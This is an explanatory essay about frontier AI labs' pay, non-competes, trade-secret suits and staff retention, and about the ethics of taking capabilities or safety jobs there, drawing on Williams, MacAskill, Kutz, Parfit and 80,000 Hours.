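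Paid leave protects a researcher's income but doesn't keep their knowledge current. Meta released the first model from its superintelligence lab about ten months after announcing the lab, so methods may change during a year away. The delay can also reduce the researcher's equity at the next employer. If that employer's share price doubles during the wait, a $4 million grant made at the end buys half as many shares as it would have at the start.

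It is unclear how much non-competes help DeepMind keep people. Nolan reports figures from the venture-capital firm SignalFire showing that DeepMind had kept 78 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic's rate was slightly higher than DeepMind's although Anthropic is based in California, where it could not enforce non-competes against its staff. Nearly eleven engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Some of that imbalance reflects DeepMind's size, since it had several times as many people who could leave, but non-competes did not stop the movement.

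California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 it has also treated them as void wherever the employee signed them, although a court in London need not follow California law. An exception for people who sell a business lets a company that buys a start-up stop the founders from immediately setting up a competitor. Otherwise, a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can resign and join a rival within days.

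Because California bans most non-competes, deferred equity is especially useful to employers there. A lab can let unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves, because the employee loses them wherever they go next. If the lab took back equity only from people who joined competitors, a court would probably treat that as a disguised non-compete.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes. The commission estimated that about 30 million workers had signed one. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The law still varies by state, though the commission can challenge particular employers' clauses. The rule would have changed little for most frontier researchers, who work in California, where non-competes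 were already unenforceable, and it would not have covered garden leave or staff in London.

### Trade-secret suits

An employer that can't prevent someone from joining a rival can still sue over what the person takes along. American law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. At an AI lab, this could include source code, a recipe for mixing training data, or the results of a failed experiment. The law does not protect general skill, though a researcher's skill can be hard to separate from their memory of what worked at their last job.

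Under federal law, a judge can order a person not to use or disclose a trade secret but cannot forbid a new job merely because of what the person knows. California's courts have likewise refused to assume that an employee will inevitably reveal secrets to a competitor. A former employer therefore needs evidence of wrongdoing, such as copied files.

xAI said it had such evidence in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models, and a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Where there is evidence of copying, then, a trade-secret suit can have some of the effect of a non-compete even in California.

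The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had said too little about what OpenAI, rather than the departing employees, had done wrong. The judge allowed xAI to revise it. Hiring many people from one competitor is lawful, so to win, a former employer has to connect the new employer to the taking or use of a secret.

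Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns an earlier stage, when recruiters allegedly used Apple codenames in conversations with prospective hires. If a recruiter mentions a secret project by name, a candidate may assume the recruiter already knows about it and speak more freely. If Apple proves this happened, the conduct would be wrong whether or not the candidate took the job. A court might instead find that the conversations covered only the candidates' own experience, which interviewers have to ask about.

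Even a weak lawsuit can discourage people from moving, since the person being sued may have to hand over phones and explain years of messages, and a strong one can be ruinous. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving-car company, sued Uber over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. It is sensible for departing researchers to take nothing with them, but they will still remember ideas from their old job, and it is less clear what they should do about those.

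### When a reward for staying affects judgement

Employers have good reasons to defer pay. If a lab handed over the whole $4 million on the first day, the engineer could leave after a month, before finishing anything useful. A cliff limits the cost of a bad hire. Young companies that don't have the cash to match Google can also offer equity, and staff who accept it share in the gains if the company succeeds.

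There are also arguments for secrecy. If a rival could freely obtain the results of expensive experiments by hiring one member of the team, labs would have less reason to run them. Labs might also tell each employee less, which would make it harder for staff to understand the risks of the whole project. And some secrets would be dangerous if they leaked, such as a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a weapon. These arguments support confidentiality better than non-competes, because Californian labs have reached the frontier without non-competes.

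Every salary gives people a reason to stay, and someone who stays six more months to collect a grant may be making an informed choice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation concerned with risks from AI, describes a more troubling case, in which some people stay after they think they should have left. It calls the pay that keeps them "golden handcuffs". It also warns that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risk. The guide draws on surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. It doesn't measure how often employees' beliefs change, so the warning is plausible but hard to quantify.

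Equity could put pressure on the engineer in the earlier example even if nobody makes a threat. After two years, at the tripled price, the engineer has $6 million in vested shares and $6 million still to vest. Suppose the engineer thinks a new model needs three more months of safety testing, and that the delay would reduce the share price by 10 percent. Resigning over the issue would cost the engineer the unvested $6 million. Persuading the company to wait would cost $1.2 million on paper, while deciding that the model is probably fine would cost nothing.

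Vesting explains only part of this conflict. Vested shares also lose value if the company delays a profitable model, so an employee who is free to leave may still hope that the risk is small. Selling the shares removes that financial interest, so share sales and listings can help employees judge the risk more freely as well as leave, provided they sell.

Large savings also make it easier to give up money on principle. Jacob Coxon forfeited equity by resigning from a lab in protest, and an employee who has already saved $10 million could do the same at less personal risk. But wealth doesn't reliably make people feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity often ask "What if that changes". Some researchers also expect AI to automate their work and reduce their bargaining power. A person who believes this is the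 last chance to earn such sums will find it harder to give up an unvested grant.

The pressure is worse when an employer can decide later what equity people keep. Under an ordinary vesting schedule, an employee who leaves after two years keeps the equity that has vested and can criticise the company without losing it. If the company can cancel those shares, or choose who may join the next share sale, even former employees have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

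The conflict of interest matters most for staff who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A lab could pay them more in cash and less in equity, though they might resent missing out on their colleagues' gains. It could also let them sell vested shares on dates fixed in advance. Leaving does not immediately solve the problem, because a lock-up may prevent former employees from selling their shares. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone with a financial stake in a company they would scrutinise.

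## Mission and other reasons for joining besides pay

Some researchers turn down their highest offer, so they must want more than pay. Axios reports that leading researchers also care about compute, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Able colleagues matter too, since nobody can train a frontier model alone.

DeepMind lost some of its appeal when it gave researchers less freedom. It had built its reputation on open-ended science such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind concentrated on Gemini, Google's commercial family of models. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". In 2025 DeepMind also introduced stricter internal reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some.

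Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan further reasons for the recent departures: rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. These motives are hard to separate, because a lab that is pulling ahead offers both more exciting work and shares that are likely to rise.

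Status also attracts people. A recruiter of technology executives told Axios that the motive was partly money and "some ego about changing the world".

### Three moves in the summer of 2026

Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced in June that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He had left Google before to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in 2024 when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license that company's technology. Days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon joined Anthropic too.

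Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his decision to leave when Kahn reported on the moves (*Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, 2026). In an announcement quoted by ITWeb, Shazeer described "a difficult decision to move on" and praised both his old and new teams. Jumper called DeepMind a "special place" (Singh, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). People usually write politely when they change jobs, so these announcements reveal little about motives.

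Lilian Weng gave reasons for leaving Thinking Machines Lab in late July. Weng had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and wrote that stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". Weng wanted a role that was "more predictable" and "scoped". Within days, OpenAI confirmed Weng was returning, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI.

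In *She left the AI race over her health*, The Next Web doubts that Weng's new job at OpenAI is calmer. But an employee with one defined project may have an easier life than a co-founder who shares responsibility for a whole company. Weng's stated reasons explain her departure from Thinking Machines better than they explain her choice of OpenAI.

### Accepting less pay for a cause

Economists have studied workers who care about an employer's purpose. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), ask how such workers change the incentives an employer has to offer. In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses an amount of effort, *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus, *b*, and also some satisfaction, worth *θ*, if the worker shares the employer's mission. The worker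 chooses the effort that maximises

*e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = *b* + *θ*. Suppose the amounts are in millions of dollars and a lab wants an 80 percent chance of success. A researcher who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of $800,000. One who values success at $300,000 for its own sake will work equally hard for a bonus of $500,000. This result concerns bonuses, and the lab may still need to pay a high salary to compete with other employers.

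Besley and Ghatak find that a shared mission can also make an organisation resist innovation. DeepMind's recent history fits their model fairly well. According to Kahn, some staff who had joined to do open-ended science disliked the turn to products, and Google has since given certain researchers stock options that vest faster than usual. Resistance to change might be useful at a lab whose staff joined to make AI safe, if they object when commercial aims start to take over.

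Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much pay scientists give up for a job they prefer. He compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in his sample had received, because comparing salaries between people would be misleading when the best scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less on average. Stern notes that firms may also allow publishing for their own benefit, as a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community.

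*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay. Others wanted a large premium, especially those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge rather than their careers. More able scientists also tended to want more. If AI researchers are similar, DeepMind's limits on publishing may have put off some of the people it most wanted to keep.

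The same basic comparison applies at a frontier lab, although junior biologists were not choosing between offers worth millions, and the freedom to publish is different from a mission to make AI safe. Someone who earns $3 million at Anthropic and turns down $5 million from Meta gives up 40 percent of the higher offer, but still earns far more than almost any other scientist.

### What the hiring figures show

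If a shared mission makes people stay, a lab known for its mission should lose fewer employees. The best-known evidence comes from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (May 2025), which measures the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. Anthropic had the highest share, and engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

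Later figures compare how many people each company hired with how many left. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* summarises a set that SignalFire published in August 2025. Zeki Data, a British firm, produced another in August 2026.

| Company | Staff kept for two years, from SignalFire (May 2025) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, from OODA Loop (August 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired per one lost, from Nolan (August 2026) |
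|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (in 2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (in 2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (in 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and advertises the database behind these figures, so it benefits when the figures attract attention. It took the retention rates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. It counted all of Meta because Meta's AI group has no separate LinkedIn page, so the 64 percent is weak evidence about Meta's AI researchers. Anthropic was still small in early 2023, so its 80 percent covers at most a few hundred early recruits. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) does not update the rates for individual labs.

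Another problem with ratios of hires to departures is that they rise when a company grows. Suppose two labs with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year. If one hires 1,000 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 and 2, although they were equally good at keeping people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that the start-ups' small size and short history make their retention hard to assess.

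Growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI since 2022. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. These figures are rough because they combine average growth over several years with ratios for a single year.

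Rising share values could also explain why people stayed. Anthropic's valuation went from about $4 billion in spring 2023 to $61.5 billion in March 2025, so the early recruits in SignalFire's figures had a strong financial reason to stay until their shares vested. But OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold over roughly the same period, and it kept fewer of its people. Something besides equity probably helped Anthropic, though not necessarily the mission. SignalFire mentions autonomy, flexible working and engineers' liking for Claude.

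The destinations of people leaving DeepMind don't suggest that mission decides most moves. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki. Meta, which had made the largest offers and has no comparable reputation for safety, drew nearly as many people as Anthropic.

### When the mission job also pays well

In the summer of 2025 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers. He argued that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and said that employees were staying anyway. Their loyalty may have been real, but it is hard to say how much money it cost them. An employee with $10 million in unvested shares who expects the price to triple would expect to make more by staying than by accepting $20 million from Meta.

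A year later, Amodei's reported worry that recruits were coming for the money drew mockery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

The worry that high pay attracts people who aren't committed to the mission still makes sense. If a lab pays less than its rivals, the people who join must value something else about it. Once it pays as much or more, committed and uncommitted candidates both have good reason to apply, and both can describe the mission well in an interview. Anthropic could cut pay to discourage uncommitted candidates, but it would then lose some excellent researchers to competitors, along with people who can't afford to earn less.

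### The mission argument

Many people who work at frontier labs are afraid of what they are building. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter in 2026 warning that AI development could outrun control, The Next Web reports. The mission argument gives such a person a reason to join anyway. It claims that joining a careful frontier lab makes the arrival of powerful AI go better, and it has four premises:

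1. Someone will build powerful AI whoever abstains.
2. A careful company at the frontier improves the outcome.
3. That company can stay careful while it competes.
4. Its staff make the difference.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who thought each premise was 80 percent likely, and treated them as independent, would give the argument a 41 percent chance of being right.

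### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

In the principles it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic presents its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

Critics answer that the labs help make this prediction come true. Each company can point to its rivals as proof that stopping would be useless, while its own progress gives those rivals a reason to hurry. Frontier researchers are also scarce, so if many refused the work, powerful AI would probably arrive later, leaving more time for safety research and legislation. Governments and scientists have held back other technologies, including human cloning.

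A defender can reply that one person or even one company refusing is very different from everyone refusing. Several companies are close to the frontier, and some are in China. According to Kahn, Google's best models had fallen behind those of two Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, on various leaderboards by June 2026. These labs would keep going if a Californian company stopped, but they might slow down, since followers learn a good deal from leaders' products and published research. The premise is therefore more convincing about whether someone will build powerful AI than about when.

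### What a careful lab adds to the race

OpenAI's 2018 Charter argues that the company has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them.

However, a careful lab is also another competitor. OpenAI was founded partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. Both groups had reasons to distrust the existing companies, but they also added money, talent and urgency to the competition.

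Anthropic at first responded by holding Claude back. It trained the first version in 2022 but initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The delay probably avoided some acceleration of AI development, but Anthropic no longer trails its competitors. Kahn describes its Mythos models, introduced in 2026, as leading the world at long autonomous tasks, particularly in coding and cybersecurity.

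Mythos also provides some of the best evidence for the premise. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partner organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. OpenAI then expanded its own cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, and was expected to limit its specialised model to selected partners. If a less careful company had developed these abilities first, it might have released them to everyone. But competition in cybersecurity products could explain OpenAI's response just as well as a shared concern for safety could. The labs had also brought closer the danger that these precautions addressed.

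### OpenAI and the pressure to compete

OpenAI's history is the hardest to reconcile with the belief that a careful company can stay careful. When it began in 2015, it said that not needing to make a financial return would let it focus on benefiting humanity. Its Charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help.

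The cost of compute soon put pressure on this plan. When OpenAI added its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and left the non-profit's board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after investors and most of the staff objected. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. This change removed the limits on returns and left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company.

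Safety work has lost out to other priorities at least once. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, said that the team had struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, a criticism Nolan also reports.

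OpenAI's defenders make a serious argument that a laboratory living on donations could not have stayed at the frontier. It would have kept its principles but had little influence over anyone else's models. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can stop a release. But this argument implies that OpenAI had to give up some of the protections that were supposed to make its presence at the frontier valuable in order to stay there. The Charter's promise has not led OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic, though OpenAI could say that the promise's conditions have not been met.

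Anthropic's founders had seen part of this happen and tried to build stronger protections. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and it created a trust to choose a majority of its directors. The trust's members own no Anthropic shares. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing would do little good while competitors carried on.

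The same month, Anthropic refused, despite pressure, to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. So a frontier lab can keep to a limit even when it loses customers by doing so. A pause in training would be a harder test, because the lab could lose its place at the frontier and, with it, the influence that the mission argument depends on.

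### How much the staff matter

Labs that ask candidates about the mission assume that employees' values affect what a company does. Amodei's reported concern about recruits' motives implies that he believes this too. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly check whether candidates are worried enough about AI, a practice that critics call cult-like.

Leike's experience is a strong objection, because if the joint head of a prominent safety team could not get the compute the company had promised, a new recruit has little chance of changing its priorities. Rapid hiring may also dilute the original culture. At the growth rate Zeki estimates for Anthropic, about three-fifths of its researchers and engineers at the end of a typical year would have joined during that year. SignalFire's 2026 report finds that frontier labs increasingly resemble large technology companies in their mix of jobs, as they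 add sales, finance and legal staff.

However, employees can do useful work without controlling the company. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw before a release may prevent harm even if executives care mainly about revenue, since a public failure would hurt sales. Someone who invents a better way to monitor models may help every lab that adopts it. How much credit either person deserves depends partly on who would otherwise have had the job.

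This makes the mission argument harder to apply to capabilities work than to safety work. A researcher who is easy to replace does little to speed up AI by joining, but probably does little to change the lab either. One who is hard to replace might make the lab more careful by joining, or slow it down by refusing. For a safety researcher, both effects can favor the same choice. To justify joining on these grounds, a gifted designer of training runs has to believe that the extra care will outweigh the extra speed.

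## Whether it is wrong to take the job

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) invented a case to test utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife is worn out from supporting the family, and their children are suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would speed up the research.

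Williams disagreed with the utilitarian answer, which is that George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and less so for what others do. The research will be his rival's doing if George declines, and accepting would mean spending his days on something he deeply opposes. Williams thought that demanding this of George because of what a stranger would otherwise do was an attack on his integrity, meaning the connection between his convictions and his actions.

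Suppose an engineer who fears that advanced AI could kill a great many people is offered capabilities work at a frontier lab. The engineer hears the same argument as George, that the lab will build the model anyway. In some ways this job is easier to defend than George's. His laboratory exists to develop weapons, while a more capable AI model could help cure diseases, and the AI lab would want to avoid any disaster.

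In other ways, taking a job at a frontier lab is harder to defend than George taking his. George badly needs the money, but someone with an offer from a frontier lab can usually earn a good living elsewhere. George would also slow the research down by taking the job, because the rival who would otherwise get it is keener. The engineer was probably the lab's first choice and would speed its research up.

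Williams's argument has little force for an engineer who thinks the risks are small, since the job would not conflict with their convictions. Taking the job could still be wrong, but only because of its effect on other people.

### Would someone else do the same work?

The replaceability argument says that this effect is close to zero. It has three premises:

1. If the engineer declines the job, the lab will hire someone else.
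2. That person will do nearly the same work.
3. Whether it is wrong to take the job depends only on the difference it makes.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates the reasoning with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, the charity worker saves only one more life a week by taking the job. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the engineer would bring a dangerous model forward by ten days and the next candidate would bring it forward by nine, the engineer brings it forward by only one day by taking the job.

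That figure depends heavily on the first premise. If there is a one-in-five chance that the lab can't fill the post, the expected difference is 2.8 days (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10).

It also leaves out what the next candidate does instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that one hire can set off a chain of replacements. Suppose the runner-up takes a job at a second lab, displacing a third candidate who would have done 90 percent as much as the runner-up and who now leaves the field. The two labs gain 10 + 9 = 19 days if the engineer takes the job and 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 days if not. The engineer's decision is now worth 1.9 days, almost twice the first estimate.

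If the second lab creates a new post for the runner-up, nobody leaves the field, and the engineer adds the full ten days. This is realistic given how fast labs are growing. The runner-up might instead go into safety research, and then taking the job would have a good side effect.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which used replaceability in its early career advice and later apologised for oversimplifying it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that a top candidate is often much better than the next one, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. It also questions the third premise, because shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them.

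80,000 Hours applies the same points to AI in its guide to frontier labs. It argues that an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the next person, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. If so, extra talent would mean more work gets done. The pay described earlier supports this. An engineer who claims in pay negotiations to be worth millions of dollars a year can't easily deny making a difference when asked about the risks.

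Hiring is imprecise, and the best of several hundred applicants for a junior job may be barely better than the second best. That applicant can reasonably argue that someone else would do the job about as well, but the argument is weak for a star researcher, whose decision matters most.

### When doing some harm might be justified

MacAskill was mainly writing about people who take a lucrative job to give much of their pay to charity. He asks which career does the most good for others rather than which careers are permissible. He excludes some jobs outright, such as being a hitman. For jobs that are merely controversial, he describes two situations in which the harm need not rule them out.

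Taking a job that causes harm can leave nobody worse off than if someone else had taken it. An engineer at an oil company, for example, might cause no more carbon emissions than a replacement would, while donating money the replacement would have kept. MacAskill compares this to Williams's example of Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth, who would have died anyway. Even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

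In the other case, the job does make some people worse off, but the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. MacAskill's example is a financial trader whose speculation on wheat hurts some poor people but whose donations help many more.

An AI engineer who is better than the runner-up can't rely on the first defence, because hiring the better engineer speeds up the lab's work and exposes people to extra risk. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis to save his Jewish workers and deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have. But an engineer who followed his example would have to deceive the lab and do the job badly. The second defence could still work, but only if the engineer's donations or influence did far more good than the engineering did harm.

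A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre warns that people tend to misjudge the balance between the harm their job does and the good their donations do. They can feel wholly responsible for the good, but they share responsibility for the harm with colleagues, so the harm feels lighter. The post cites a Wall Street veteran who believed that people in the mortgage securities business could not undo the damage they had caused even by giving away everything they had ever earned.

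MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but thinks few job-seekers are in George's position. Many have no deep objection to the work, and some object because they haven't noticed that the job could serve their cause. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to fund Karl Marx, which MacAskill considers a sign of integrity. An engineer who joins a lab to make AI safer might defend the job in the same way. But Engels could see that Marx was getting the money, while the engineer has to trust the mission argument, which depends on how the lab behaves in the future.

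### Sharing responsibility with thousands of others

People may share the blame for what their group does even if they make almost no difference to it. Philosophers discuss this as complicity, which is moral responsibility for helping with a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together.

In *Complicitous Accountability*, Christopher Kutz (2010) considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally took part in the raid. His principle, which *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes, is that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, whatever difference they make. If he is right, the third premise of the replaceability argument is false.

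An engineer who joins a team to train a model is certainly taking part intentionally. But Kutz's principle applies only if the group is doing something wrong, and training a model is not obviously wrong in the way that burning a city is. The most plausible charge is that a lab exposes billions of people to a serious danger without their consent. Anyone who accepts this charge can't excuse joining by saying that one engineer's part is small, though people who believe the lab reduces the danger will reject the charge.

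Disapproving of what the lab does may not excuse taking the job either. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims. The philosopher Katz objects that requiring a contribution brings back the original problem, since one person among thousands may contribute nothing that matters.

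Lepora and Goodin offer a possible answer with the example of a firing squad. Four marksmen shoot a prisoner, who would have died even if any one of them had held fire. Lepora and Goodin still count each shot as a contribution, because it would have been decisive if the other three guns had jammed. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further and blames anyone who knowingly participates, even if their actions have no effect.

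Lepora and Goodin argue that how much blame a participant deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the person shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Suppose a lab recklessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon. A head of training who designed the model and pushed for an early launch contributed a great deal and shared the lab's purpose. An accountant who knew about the danger contributed far less. Lepora and Goodin also allow other considerations to outweigh this blame, so a job that involves some complicity may still be the right one to take.

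*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, distinguishes people who help with a wrong from those who carry it out together. Its examples of the second group include a bank robber's getaway driver and consultants who customise and install a tracking database for an oppressive regime. The people who design and train a reckless lab's model would probably belong in that group too.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics*, gives the best-known argument that tiny contributions can be seriously wrong. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim ends up in severe pain, although no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer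 makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, because they knowingly cause the suffering together.

Similarly, if a thousand engineers each bring a dangerous model forward by about nine hours, together they bring it forward by a year. But the torturers know what their switches do, while AI researchers disagree about whether faster progress will hurt anyone. The comparison therefore applies only to engineers who have good reason to expect harm.

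Parfit later abandoned part of this view. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He proposed judging an act by its expected effects, weighting the value of each possible effect by its probability.

Even a small chance of causing a huge harm can count heavily against taking a job. Parfit argued in 1984 that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If joining a lab had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. But a safety researcher with the same chance of preventing that disaster would save 1,000 lives in expectation, so whether it is wrong to join depends on what the job involves.

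### Capabilities, safety, security and support jobs

80,000 Hours advises people to avoid jobs that mainly speed up progress towards AI powerful enough to transform society, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. It believes training ever larger models speeds up that progress the most. Adapting a finished model for customers does so less directly, by bringing in money for the next one. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions for people who have great confidence in a company's leadership.

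Another argument is that slowing down could backfire. If the chip supply keeps growing while AI research stands still, progress could be faster and more dangerous once research resumes. This is possible, but it is a weak reason to take a capabilities job at a lab that is itself paying for more chips.

Security staff protect models from theft. 80,000 Hours guesses that this is useful even at an irresponsible company, because thieves could remove a model's safeguards. Security work also protects the company's commercial lead, but a stolen model is more dangerous to the public than a slightly richer company.

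Support staff include recruiters, fundraisers, lawyers and people in sales and communications. Someone who raises a billion dollars for compute can speed up AI more than a junior programmer can, even though support staff may seem further from the danger than engineers. The guide puts most of these jobs in the same category as capabilities work, but makes an exception for some, such as helping a safety team work with the rest of the company.

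80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one of the guide's three surveys, asked 22 people the organisation considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. The sample is too small, and too dependent on whom 80,000 Hours chose to ask, to show which view is most common among experts, but the answers show why experts disagree. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

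One respondent thought that an extra capabilities researcher makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. Another said that individual top researchers account for much of the field's progress, and that each one who switches to safety both slows capabilities and advances safety. These answers are compatible if the first applies to average researchers and the second to top ones. The first may still understate an average researcher's effect at a frontier lab, since most conference authors don't have access to frontier compute.

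Several respondents supported taking a capabilities job to learn skills for later safety work, though some set conditions, such as keeping friends outside the lab who still worry about AI. One suggested first asking to join the safety team, which candidates may wrongly assume they can't do. Another advised against any capabilities job that would involve publishing advances or would attract more people and money to the field. 80,000 Hours is itself wary of doing harm now to do good later, because people can use that reasoning to justify almost anything.

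### The dispute over safety jobs

Some critics say that a person who fears advanced AI should never work at a frontier lab, even on safety. They argue that most of the labs' safety research either improves the next product, as training on human ratings did, or gives the company an excuse to keep building larger models, without solving the problem of controlling AI smarter than people. Studying how a model works internally could reveal more efficient ways to train one, and engineers can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for raising a model's score. A lab might also keep an important safety discovery to itself.

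The critics' main concern is lost time. One of the 80,000 Hours respondents imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it. If the world has only five years between the arrival of such AI and a disaster, researchers have to start well before it arrives, and anything that makes it arrive sooner leaves them less of the time they need.

People who defend taking safety jobs at the labs reply that the labs have the strongest models, the most compute and many of the best colleagues. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of the research on making models do what people intend reduces risk overall, even when it also speeds up progress. Labs also have to use a safety method before it can protect anyone. Critics answer that the labs' other engineers could apply published methods, but those engineers may lack the time or expertise to do it well.

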